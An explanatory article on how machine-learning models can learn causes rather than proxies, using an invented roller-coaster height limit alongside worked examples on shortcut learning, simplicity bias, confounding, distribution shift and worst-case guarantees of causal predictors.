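# Learning causes rather than correlations in machine learning: height, age and the roller coaster

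## What does it mean for a model to learn a cause rather than a correlate?

In machine learning, a computer infers a rule from examples instead of a person writing the rule by hand. Each example usually pairs some inputs, called features, with a target, the thing to predict. A hospital might use the age, blood pressure and test results of past patients as features and their survival as the target. Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit those examples, and the hospital then applies the model to patients whose outcomes are not yet known.

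How well a model fits the data does not depend on whether a feature influences the target or only varies with it. If a feature influences the target, changing the feature would change the target too. In *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook on causal inference, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) use the standard example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because hot weather raises both. Closing every ice cream shop would not change the crime rate. A model could still forecast crime rather well from ice cream sales, but the forecast can mislead someone deciding what to do about crime, and it may fail in a place with hot summers and no ice cream.

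### A ride with a height limit

The difference is easy to calculate for an invented roller coaster that admits children who are at least 120 cm tall. Its visitors are between 4 and 10 years old, with each year of age equally common. At every age, heights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 80 + 6 × age cm and a standard deviation of 6 cm, so six-year-olds average 116 cm and about two thirds of them are between 110 and 122 cm tall. The attendant measures each child's height and considers nothing else.

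The heights in the example are close to those of real children. *2000 CDC Growth Charts for the United States* (Kuczmarski, Ogden and Guo, 2002) gives the median height of American children for each month of age. Its charts are based on nationally representative data that the CDC, the US public health agency, dates to 1963–1994. The table compares the example with the chart medians at about each birthday.

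| Age | Mean height in the example (cm) | Chart median, boys (cm) | Chart median, girls (cm) | Share tall enough in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 104 | 102.5 | 101.0 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 110 | 109.2 | 108.0 | 5% |
| 6 | 116 | 115.7 | 115.0 | 25% |
| 7 | 122 | 122.0 | 121.8 | 63% |
| 8 | 128 | 128.1 | 127.8 | 91% |
| 9 | 134 | 133.7 | 133.1 | 99% |
| 10 | 140 | 138.8 | 138.2 | over 99.9% |

The example's mean heights are within 3 cm of the chart's. Part of the gap arises because "aged four" can mean exactly four or any age from four up to five, and many four-year-olds are closer to five. A US survey table for 1988–1994, *Height in centimeters for persons 2-19 years*, groups children by whole year of age and gives average heights of 105.2 cm for four-year-old boys and 112.3 cm for five-year-old boys. The example's means fall between the chart's figures for exact ages and the survey's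 averages for whole years.

The example's spread of heights is less realistic. It uses a standard deviation of 6 cm at every age, but the figures from Kuczmarski and colleagues imply about 4.3 cm at age four, 5.5 cm at seven and 6.7 cm at ten. The example's spread is therefore too wide for the youngest children, and it lets too many of them ride. On the chart, fewer than 3% of children have reached 120 cm by their fifth birthday, compared with 5% of the example's five-year-olds. The arguments below don't depend on this difference.

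The last column depends on how far each age's mean height is from the limit. For six-year-olds, the limit is 4 cm above the mean, which is two thirds of a standard deviation, so 25% are tall enough if heights follow a bell curve. For seven-year-olds, it is 2 cm below the mean, and 63% are tall enough. Across all ages, 54.8% of the children may ride.

Suppose someone trains a model on records of past visitors that give ages but no heights. The best available rule is "seven or older", which is right for 88.9% of children, while "at least 120 cm" is right for all of them. No other rule based on age alone can beat "seven or older", because it already gives the correct answer for most children of each age. Moving the cut-off to eight lowers the figure to 85.2%, and moving it to six lowers it to 81.9%. The rule is wrong about the 4.3% of children who are under seven but tall enough, and the 6.7%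 who are seven or older but too short. About four fifths of its mistakes concern six- and seven-year-olds.

### Four kinds of feature

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and without loops. For the ride it reads:

age → height → admission

The arrows into a variable represent a mechanism, the process by which the variable's direct causes determine its value, or at least its probabilities. A short computer program can express both mechanisms here. It picks an age between 4 and 10, then sets height to 80 + 6 × age plus a random deviation with a standard deviation of 6 cm. It sets admission to "yes" if height is at least 120 cm and to "no" otherwise. Running the program a few thousand times simulates a day's visitors. Age is used in the line that sets height, but the line that sets admission uses only height.

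It would be careless to call age a coincidental correlate. Children are taller at eight than at six because two more years have passed, and a refused child who comes back after two years will probably get in. Age is an earlier cause of admission, and so it counts as a causal feature, meaning an input whose change would change the target. It is also a proxy, meaning an input that predicts the target only because it goes along with a direct cause. Height is the direct cause: it acts on admission without passing through any other measured variable. (It is the direct cause of *admission*. Whether height is itself a proxy for safety on the ride is another matter.)

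What sets age apart from height is that age adds nothing once height is known. Among children of 123 cm, the six-year-olds board and so do the nine-year-olds. In symbols,

P(admitted | height, age) = P(admitted | height),

where the bar means "given". Statisticians express this by saying that admission is conditionally independent of age given height.

Two other features are shoe size and owning a photo of oneself on the ride. Shoe size correlates with height because both depend on how far the child's body has grown, which nobody at the park records. Growth is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. Only riders can buy a photo, and half of them do. The full graph is age → growth → height → admission → photo, with a side arrow from growth to shoe size.

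| Feature | Kind | New information once height is known? | Would changing it change admission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | direct cause | (is height) | yes |
| Age | earlier cause, and a proxy | no | yes, by way of height |
| Shoe size | proxy through a confounder | no | no |
| Ride photo | effect feature, which the target influences | none while the attendant makes no errors | no |

The photo is a very good predictor. Predicting "yes" for every child who is seven or older *or* owns a photo is right for 91.1% of children, which is better than using age alone. The gain is useless to the attendant, because no child at the gate has the photo yet.

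The photo also differs from the proxies when the attendant makes mistakes. Suppose the attendant misreads the board at random for one child in twenty. Once height is known, age and shoe size still don't help predict who got in. But if a 118 cm child has a photo, that proves the child got in, because the photo depends on the attendant's actual decision, including any misreading. A model trained to predict well will therefore use the photo.

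One can find these independences by looking at the graph, without any calculation, using the rules in DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, a tutorial adapted from Pearl's book *Causality*. Every path between two variables, whichever way its arrows point, carries an association unless something blocks it. Conditioning on a variable (looking only at cases that share its value) blocks any path on which that variable is a link in a chain, as height is between age and admission, or the source of a fork, as growth is between shoe size and height. The only path from shoe size to admission goes through growth and then height, so comparing children of equal height blocks it.

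A collider is a variable at which two arrows on a path meet head to head. Unlike other variables on a path, it blocks the path unless we condition on it or on one of its effects. Height is a collider between age and being tall for one's age. These two are unrelated in the whole population but strongly related among the children on the ride, because any four-year-old aboard is at least 16 cm taller than the average for that age, while nearly every ten-year-old is tall enough to ride. A researcher who collected data only from riders would find that the youngest children are very tall for their age. The pattern would be real in those data, but being young does not cause children to be tall for their age.

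### Observing a height and setting one

An intervention sets a variable from outside, and setting X to the value x is written do(X = x). Intervening changes the system, whereas when we condition on a variable, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell write, "we change nothing; we merely narrow our focus" to some of the cases. To represent an intervention on the graph, we delete every arrow that points into the variable we set, because its usual causes no longer determine its value, and leave all other arrows in place.

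Suppose a six-year-old measures 117 cm. The age-based model uses only P(admitted | age = 6), which is 25%, so it correctly predicts a refusal. Her brother then puts thick insoles in her shoes, and she measures 121 cm. Because she is still six, the model again gives 25% and predicts a refusal, but the attendant admits her. P(admitted | do(height = 121)) describes this second visit and equals 1 for a child of any age, just as P(admitted | do(height = 117)) equals 0. With the insoles, her measured height no longer depends only on her growth, but admission still depends on measured height in the same way.

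The textbook also states that the intervention must have no side effects. If the attendant spots the insoles and turns the girl away for cheating, the insoles have affected admission by a route other than height, and the graph needs an arrow for that route.

For some features, observing and setting come to the same thing. No arrow enters age in the graph, so there is nothing to delete, and P(admitted | do(age = 7)) equals P(admitted | age = 7), or 63%. (Setting a child's age sounds like science fiction, but waiting a year does it. Altering the birth date on a form does not, because that changes a record and leaves the child as short as before.)

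Shoe size is where the two part company. Big shoes are good evidence that a child will get in. To find out what would happen if the park issued every child with shoes of size s, one uses the adjustment formula, which here takes the form

P(admitted | do(shoe size = s)) = Σₕ P(admitted | shoe size = s, height = h) × P(height = h).

The sum is the average, over the heights in the whole population, of the share of children with height h and shoe size s who get in. That share is 1 at any height from 120 cm up and 0 below that, whatever the shoe size. The sum is therefore 54.8%, the share of children who are tall enough, for every value of s, so changing the children's shoes has no effect on how many get in.

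The basic formula averages over the direct causes of the variable one sets. For shoe size that would be growth, which nobody measured. Height can be used instead of growth because it meets Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's backdoor criterion. It is not an effect of shoe size, and it blocks every path that has an arrow into shoe size.

Adjusting for more variables can hide a real effect. Waiting from age six to seven raises a child's chance of getting on the ride from 25% to 63%. Age has this effect only through height, so comparing children of equal height shows no effect of age.

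Such errors can change the direction of an estimated effect as well as its size. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through an example with 700 patients in which a drug looks harmful or helpful depending on the calculation. Among men, 93% of those who took the drug recovered, against 87% of those who did not; among women, it was 73% against 69%. In the pooled data, those who took the drug did worse, 78% against 83%, because most of them were women, who recovered less often with or without it. Averaging over the two sexes with the adjustment formula gives 83.2% recovery if everyone took the drug and 78.2% if nobody did, a benefit of five percentage points. Both comparisons use the same data, so choosing between them requires the causal graph. Here the adjusted comparison is right because sex influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. If the third variable had been blood pressure measured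 after treatment, which the drug affects, the pooled comparison would have been right.

### What a model might have learned

So when someone claims that a model has "learned the cause", the claim could be about at least three different things.

In the most modest sense, a model learns a cause if it uses the right input. Its output changes with height and, at a fixed height, does not change with age, shoe size or anything else. We can test this by changing one input at a time and checking whether the output changes. A model that consists only of a height threshold of 120 cm passes this test. But it contains no information about what determines height, so a parent can't use it to predict whether a child will be tall enough to ride next summer.

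Learning the causal graph is a separate achievement. The arrow from age to height shows the parent that waiting can help, but the graph contains no quantities. A model could have the whole graph right without knowing whether the height limit is 120 cm or 130 cm, and a rule learned from ages alone would then be better at predicting who can ride.

Learning a cause can also mean learning to predict the result of an intervention. A correct graph and the probabilities are often enough for this, as with the shoes, although unmeasured confounders can make it impossible. An experiment can do it without a graph. A park that handed out insoles of random thickness and recorded who got in would learn the effect of height directly, since nothing about the children would influence which insoles they received. Because of the randomisation, the chance of getting in among children observed with a given thickness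 would be the same as if the park had given that thickness to every child.

The model consisting of the number 120 lacks this last ability. It gives the right answer about the girl with the insoles because no confounder links height to admission in the graph, so the pattern in past records happens to match what an intervention would produce. A model trained on shoe size alone would also learn a cut-off and apply it in the same way, but anyone who used it to predict the effects of interventions would wrongly conclude that bigger shoes get a child onto the ride. Both models just compare an input with a number, so an engineer who inspected them without the input labels could not tell which one relied on the cause.

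## Why does ordinary training pick up proxies such as age?

Ordinary training, technically called empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Causes play no part in this definition, but ordinary training will still find the height rule if the park has plenty of records giving every child's exact height and the model is flexible enough to represent a cut-off. The rule "at least 120 cm" makes no mistakes on those records, while a rule that lets age overrule height makes some. A decision tree, which divides the data by one feature at a time, would divide the children once by height and stop, because no errors would remain. Its cut-off would be nearly right, because it has to fall between the heights of the tallest refused child and the shortest admitted child. Among 1,000 of the example's visitors, those heights typically differ by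 about a millimetre.

Real data often fall short of this. Age can then enter the model for several reasons, and sometimes using it is the best anyone could do.

### When the direct cause is missing

If the records contain no heights, a model can only use things that correlate with height, such as age. The rule "seven or older" loses some accuracy, but a parent can still use the age figures behind it to predict correctly how waiting a year would change a child's chance of admission, because no confounder links age to admission. Leaving out a confounder does more harm than leaving out height, because it can make such predictions wrong.

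scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, a worked example from the developers of a widely used machine learning library, simulates such a case. It generates hourly wages for 10,000 people with the formula

wage = 2.0 × degree + 5.0 × ability + 0.2 × experience + 1.0 × parent's wage + noise,

where "degree" is 1 for people with a college degree and 0 for everyone else. Ability also makes a degree more likely. A linear regression with all four inputs recovers the true coefficients and explains 97.5% of the variation in wages among people outside the training data. Without ability, the regression still explains 96.8%, but its coefficient for a degree is too high. The code implies a value of about 3.0 instead of 2.0.

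The extra 1.0 comes from ability. Graduates in the simulation score about 0.19 higher on ability than non-graduates whose parents earn the same, and each unit of ability adds 5.0 to the wage. The regression has no column for ability, so it attributes the resulting difference of almost 1.0 to the degree. In general,

coefficient found = true effect + (effect of the missing variable) × (difference in the missing variable per unit of the feature, with the other inputs held equal).

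Accuracy hardly drops, because parents' wages alone account for more than four fifths of the variation. The score therefore shows almost no sign of a problem, and for pure prediction there isn't one. If two people have the same experience and equally well-paid parents, but only one has a degree, the graduate will earn about 3.0 more on average. But giving the other person a degree would add only 2.0. The two numbers differ because the degree is both a direct cause of the wage and a proxy for ability.

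The best-known medical case also involves a missing variable. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one method produced readable rules, one of which gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. Patients with asthma did die less often than the others in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked very well.

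The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still considered the networks too risky to use on patients, because they had surely picked up the asthma pattern too and nobody could tell what else they had picked up. Logistic regression had the same fault, but a researcher could see its weight on asthma and change it. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 patients, asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspected the same explanation.

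The 46 features in those records covered each patient's history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but not the intensive care that followed. In a causal graph, asthma affects the risk of death by two paths. The illness itself raises the risk, and the intensive care it leads to lowers it. Without a feature for care, a model can learn only the combined effect, which is correct as long as hospitals go on treating asthmatic patients as before. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, these patients would lose the care that had made their risk low. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) said the model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it for treatment decisions.

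Newer methods and newer data have not removed the problem. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) analysed pneumonia records from 1989 and found that the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and over 30% lower with past chest pain. These figures did not depend on the type of model. The paper also analysed three decades of intensive-care records from a single hospital system. Patients with blood sodium above 155 units, which is dangerously high, died less often than patients at 145, the edge of the healthy range. Very high levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, showed a similar reversal, which grew stronger over the years, probably because treatment for the sickest patients had improved. That improvement made the records a worse guide to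 who needs treatment.

### When the direct cause is measured with error

Nobody can record ability directly. According to the scikit-learn documentation, researchers estimate it with tools such as IQ tests, which also partly measure education. The data then contain only an imprecise measure of the direct cause.

Suppose a camera at the park entrance estimates each child's height and the park stores its readings, while the attendant still measures children exactly. Let H be a child's true height, m the average height for the child's age, and R the camera's reading. At any given age, H varies around m with a standard deviation of 6 cm, so its variance is 36 cm². R equals H plus a random error that is unrelated to the child and has a standard deviation of s.

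One could estimate H by the reading alone or by the average for the age alone. A mixture gives weight w to the reading and 1 − w to the average:

estimate = w × R + (1 − w) × m.

This estimate misses the true height by w × (camera error) − (1 − w) × (H − m). The two deviations are independent, so the expected squared miss is

w² × s² + (1 − w)² × 36,

which is smallest when w = 36 / (36 + s²). Because heights and camera errors both follow bell curves, no more complicated formula can do better.

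With a camera error of 6 cm, w is one half, and the best estimate is half the reading plus half the average for the age. With an error of 3 cm, the weights are 0.8 on the reading and 0.2 on the average. With no error, w is 1 and the estimate does not depend on age.

When the less accurate camera measures a six-year-old at 122 cm, the best estimate of the child's true height is 119 cm and the chance of being tall enough is 41%. For a nine-year-old with the same reading, the estimate is 128 cm and the chance is 97%. A model that predicts well must treat these two children differently. The table shows how often the best rule of each kind is right.

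| Camera error | Reading alone | Age alone | Reading and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 88.9% | 100% |
| 3 cm | 94.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% |
| 6 cm | 88.7% | 88.9% | 91.9% |

With the 6 cm camera, the "height" column predicts admission no better than age does. On this population, a developer who deleted age because it isn't the direct cause would lose three percentage points of accuracy and gain nothing.

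In the causal graph, the camera's reading is an effect of height, so comparing children with equal readings does not block the path from age through height to admission. The reading is itself a proxy, since changing the number in the camera's files would not get anyone onto the ride.

Relying partly on age causes errors when a child's height changes but age does not, because the model's estimate changes by only half as much as the height. The camera would, on average, measure the six-year-old at 117 cm without her insoles and 121 cm with them. The model would estimate 116.5 and 118.5 cm, so it would predict a refusal both times and be wrong the second time. Because the estimate is partly based on age, it also depends on children of each age staying as tall, on average, as those in the records.

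### When few cases separate the two rules

If the heights are again exact, the age rule and the height rule give the same answer for 88.9% of children, so only the other 11.1% provide evidence about which is right. A random sample of 20 records has about a one in ten chance of including none of these children. In that case both rules fit the data perfectly, and average error can't be used to choose between them.

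More records would soon distinguish the height rule from the age rule if they included enough children on whom the two disagree. If the park kept records only for visitors aged four, five, nine and ten, the rules would disagree on 1.5% of them. With only four- and ten-year-olds, they would disagree on about 0.2%. Collecting more records of the same kind leaves these proportions unchanged. If the attendant also misreads the board for 5% of children, as in the earlier example, the records contain far more mistakes than disagreements between the rules. Most training procedures tolerate a few errors to avoid fitting noise, so they could easily treat these disagreements as noise too.

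*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which of them training produces. If the resulting function relies on a proxy that fails elsewhere, it is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term and illustrated it with a small experiment. The researchers trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned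 to classify the objects by where they were.

A person would sort the pictures by shape, but the training data fit at least three rules: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Developers usually test a model on a random part of their data that they have set aside. That wouldn't have revealed the problem here, because the test pictures would have had the same arrangement. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

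They also argue that very large datasets still contain shortcuts, because many come from regularities in the world, such as cows mostly standing on grass. Other shortcuts come from the way people collect data. Bell and Wang describe a model that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position differs between hospitals, and so does the share of patients with pneumonia, so the model could predict fairly well just by recognising the hospital. It did much worse on scans from hospitals outside its training data.

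### When the proxy is easier to learn

A network sometimes learns the proxy even when the training data contain plenty of cases where the rules give different answers. Many researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training methods to find simple models. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong this tendency is in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

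Their test images each stacked two smaller images, pairing a handwritten zero with a photograph of a car in one class and a handwritten one with a photograph of a truck in the other. Either half was enough to identify the class, although the digits are much easier to tell apart. The researchers trained four standard image networks on 50,000 such pairs, and all four reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers then swapped the digits at random between images, so that the digits no longer indicated the class, the networks' outputs became unrelated to the right answer. Swapping the photographs instead had practically no effect. The networks had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks, though one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

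One might reply that the networks had no reason to look further, since the digits were always right. The team therefore ran another experiment, in which the simple feature was worse than the alternatives. Its inputs were plain numbers. A single cut-off on one of them gave the right class for 95% of cases. Each of the others gave it for 100%, but the two classes alternated across seven bands of values. (A ride would have such a rule if it admitted children between 100 and 105 cm, refused them between 105 and 110, admitted them between 110 and 115, and so on.)

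Small networks trained on these data scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new cases. When the researchers shuffled the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks were relying on that feature alone. When the researchers removed this slightly unreliable shortcut from the data, networks of the same kind learned the banded features and scored 100%.

Accuracy on the training data was between 98% and 99.9%, which suggests the networks had memorised most of the exceptions to the simple rule. A simple rule with memorised exceptions has almost as low a training error as the correct rule. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps, reached the simple rule first. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and two predictive inputs, one simple and one banded. In that network, training gives the simple input a large weight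 and leaves the weights on the banded input close to their random starting values.

A feature's simplicity is measured here by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. Age and height are equally simple by this measure, since each needs one cut-off, so simplicity bias would not lead a model with both columns to favour age. The bias would matter if the model had to work from photographs. Suppose the park gave yellow wristbands to children under seven and blue ones to everyone else. Telling yellow from blue is much easier than judging height from an image, so a network might well rely on the colour instead.

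It is less certain how far this carries over to real data. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that the misleading features in real datasets are the simple ones. They tried many training settings and also combined several networks, but neither approach removed the bias. They say this doesn't prove that removing it is impossible. Their data were partly artificial because, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, researchers lacked a general definition of a feature and had to build datasets in which the features were obvious. Morwani's team supplied a definition and established the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

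### Backgrounds and familiar objects

The standard real example comes from photographs of animals. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with a commercial image tagger's labels for three pictures of cows. The tagger recognised the cow on an alpine pasture, but for a cow on a beach its top five labels included "beach" and "seashore" and no animal. Later accounts, including Bell and Wang's, describe a model trained to tell cows from camels, but the paper's experiment concerned wild animals such as coyotes and bobcats in the American Southwest.

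The images in "Recognition in Terra Incognita" came from camera traps, which take pictures when something moves or gives off heat. The cameras stay in one place, so the background at each site hardly changes. The researchers trained a network on images from ten sites, then tested it on images taken at those sites on different days and at nine new sites in the same region. It misclassified 19.06% of animal images at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

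Scenery seems to explain only part of the network's errors at new sites. Cropping each image to the animal, which removed most of the background, halved the errors, to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. The error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ from site to site, and they affect the animal's appearance as well as its surroundings. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) describes generalising to new sites as an active research topic, but argues that ecologists often need something else.

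A more direct test is to vary the surroundings. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in their usual surroundings and in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, do reasonably well on the usual photographs and significantly worse on the others. But a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model relies on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested 18 CLIP models and found that most failures were confusions between similar classes, which can have other causes.

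Removing the object avoids this difficulty, because any report of it must then come from something else. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such a test on a model that answers questions about images. The model reported an object in 61.2% of cases when it was shown only the background in which that object usually appears, and in 64.8% of cases when the researchers had edited the object out of the picture.

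A familiar object can act as a proxy, just as age does for height. An animal's species is excellent evidence of how many legs it has, so a model that answers "four" for every puma will almost never be wrong on ordinary photographs. Almost no pumas have five legs, so recalling the usual number and counting the legs give the same answer on nearly all training images. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used edited pictures to make the two answers differ. When asked whether an animal had four legs, and similar questions about other familiar subjects, five models were right about every original picture but only 25.11% of the edited ones. Counting accuracy on edited pictures was 17.05%, and it rose by 21 percentage points when the researchers removed the background.

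*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) repeated this kind of comparison for several types of question. The table gives its results for two models from 2025. "Usual answer" is the share of edited images for which the model gave the answer that would normally be right.

| Type of question | GPT-5: original | GPT-5: edited | GPT-5: usual answer | Claude Sonnet 4: original | Claude Sonnet 4: edited | Claude Sonnet 4: usual answer |
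|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an object present? | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% | 88.8% | 62.3% | 36.2% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% | 84.1% | 19.5% | 73.7% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% | 55.5% | 42.6% | 56.0% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% | 77.7% | 67.3% | 32.3% |
| Medical | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 56.8% |

The drop is by far the largest for counting, and nearly all the wrong answers were the usual ones. GPT-5 did better on the edited industrial images, so the habit is stronger in some areas than in others. Both models have successors, which may behave differently.

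*CounterCount* (2026) tested people and 16 models on original and edited pictures. People counted almost perfectly on both, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply on the edited ones, so the edited pictures are not simply harder. The models' calculations gave too little weight, known as attention, to the parts of the image that had to be counted. Increasing that weight improved their answers, so the information needed for a correct count had been available to them.

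*MIRAGE* (Asadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models score strikingly well on image benchmarks, including medical ones, when they receive the questions without the images. In the most extreme case, a model ranked first on a standard test of questions about chest X-rays without access to the X-rays.

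## Why should causal features hold up when the population changes, and when do they fail?

A model that relies on a proxy can keep predicting well as long as new cases resemble its training data. The risk arises when the data it is used on differ from the training data, which is called a distribution shift. Suppose the owners of the roller coaster open a second park in a region where children are 6 cm shorter at every age, and keep the limit of 120 cm. The rule "at least 120 cm" is still right for every child, but the accuracy of "seven or older" falls from 88.9% to 81.9%.

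The age rule makes most of its mistakes at the second park on seven-year-olds. Each age group there is as tall as the group one year younger at the first park, so only 25% of seven-year-olds are tall enough, compared with 63% at the first park. The rule still predicts that all of them will get in. Retraining on the second park's records would produce the rule "eight or older", which is right for 88.9% of visitors there.

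### Mechanisms that change separately

The probability of meeting a child with a particular age, height and result at the gate is a product of three factors, one for each variable in the graph:

P(age, height, admission) = P(age) × P(height | age) × P(admission | height).

P(age) is the mix of ages among the visitors, while P(height | age) and P(admission | height) are the mechanisms that determine height and admission. The second park differs from the first only in P(height | age). Its attendant follows the same procedure, so P(admission | height) is the same, and a model that has learned this factor needs no correction.

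The same probability can be written in the opposite order, as P(admission) × P(height | admission) × P(age | height). The two products are equal for any one park, but all three factors of the second product differ between the parks. At the second park, 40.5% of children get in instead of 54.8%, those who get in are shorter on average, and a child of any given height is likely to be older. The change affects a single factor only when the factors follow the arrows of the causal graph.

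The general principle, called invariance, is that the probabilities of the target, given all its direct causes, stay the same under interventions on any variable except the target. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, cite work on invariance going back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1944. They also cite a 2017 textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf for the hope that models built on invariant mechanisms will work in new places.

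Probability theory does not guarantee that mechanisms change one at a time. The managers of the second park might lower the limit to 114 cm because they were turning away too many customers. Heights and the limit would then have changed together. The age rule would again be right for 88.9% of children, and the rule "at least 120 cm" for only 85.7%, so the proxy would predict more accurately than the direct cause.

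A rule's accuracy can also change even when the relationship it relies on is invariant. If only the mix of ages changes, P(admission | age) stays the same, and "seven or older" remains the best rule that uses age alone. But at a party for equal numbers of six- and seven-year-olds, the rule would be right for only 68.9% of them, because age predicts admission least well at these ages.

### The worst-case guarantee

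For linear models, there is a precise version of the argument. Take a target Y with one feature X:

Y = βX + noise.

Here β is the causal coefficient, the amount by which Y changes when an intervention raises X by one unit. The noise averages zero, and interventions on X do not affect it. A model that predicts bX misses by (β − b)X + noise. If someone sets X to the value x, the expected squared miss is

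(β − b)² × x² + variance of the noise.

With b = β, the first term disappears and the error is the same for every x. With any other b, a large enough x makes the error as large as one likes. The causal coefficient therefore has the lowest worst-case error. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give the result for any number of features:

b_causal = the b that minimises max_F E_F[(Y − b·X)²].

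F ranges over all the distributions that interventions on the features can produce, and E_F is the average under F. The theorem is credited to a 2018 paper by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. Nastl and Hardt state a version that also covers nonlinear models and other measures of error.

Anyone relying on this guarantee in a new park or hospital must assume that the features include every direct cause of the target, that there are no hidden confounders, and that the mechanism producing the target has not changed.

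The age rule shows that a causal feature can give unstable predictions when the first assumption fails. Age is a cause of admission, but the rule still lost seven percentage points at the second park. If nobody records heights, the step from age to height becomes part of the process that leads from the model's input to its target, and that step changed between the parks.

Hidden confounding causes two separate problems, which a simulated example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues makes visible. One can think of X and Y as the activity of two genes, and of H as a third gene that regulates both and that nobody measured. The data come from two experimental batches, coded A = +1 and A = −1:

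X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise.

H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but ordinary regression of Y on X gives about 1.67, because a high X is also a sign of a high H. So training on the direct cause alone doesn't find the predictor the guarantee covers. The wage regression without ability had the same problem, giving a degree a coefficient of 3.0 instead of 2.0.

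The second problem remains even if an experiment shows that the true coefficient is 1. The guarantee covers interventions on X, but a new population might differ in H. If H is t units higher there, the equations give an expected squared error of 5 + 4t² for the causal coefficient and about 3.2 + 1.8t² for the ordinary one. The causal coefficient is worse for every t because it doesn't use X as evidence about H. Rothenhäusler and colleagues plot a similar case, in which the direct causal effect predicts worse than ordinary regression whatever the size of the shift.

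The third assumption fails when the park raises its limit to 130 cm. The old height rule now wrongly predicts admission for everyone between 120 and 130 cm, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 76.2%. The age rule's accuracy drops to 73.6%. Both rules are now poor, and the one based on the direct cause is less than three percentage points more accurate.

But the height rule is much easier to repair. Replacing 120 with 130 makes it right for everyone again, and a single sign at the gate gives the new number. The age rule needs new records, and even the best replacement, "nine or older", is right for only 89.0% of people. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) studies this kind of advantage for models of one cause and one effect. If a shift is an intervention on a few mechanisms, only those parts of the causal model need updating. The paper finds that a causal model adapts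 faster by a large factor when the intervention is on the cause.

### What the protection costs

Protecting against the worst case can make predictions worse in ordinary cases. The height camera from the previous section has an error with a standard deviation of 6 cm. At the first park, the best estimate of a child's true height is half the camera's reading plus half the average height for the child's age, and its expected squared error is 18 cm². Using the reading alone doubles this to 36 cm², the variance of the camera's error.

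Now suppose someone uses the same estimates where children are d cm shorter for their age. The average for the age is then d cm too high, and it counts for half of the mixed estimate, so the expected squared error becomes

18 + d²/4.

The reading alone still has an error of 36, since the camera is equally inaccurate everywhere. The two errors are equal when d² = 72, or d ≈ 8.5 cm. At the second park, where d is 6 cm, the mixture has an error of 27, so using age still helps.

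The weight on the reading, w, can also be between one half and one. The error is 36w² + (1 − w)² × (36 + d²), and the table gives it for four weights.

| Weight on the reading | Same heights | 6 cm shorter | 12 cm shorter | 24 cm shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 18 | 27 | 54 | 162 |
| 2/3 | 20 | 24 | 36 | 84 |
| 5/6 | 26 | 27 | 30 | 42 |
| 1 (reading alone) | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

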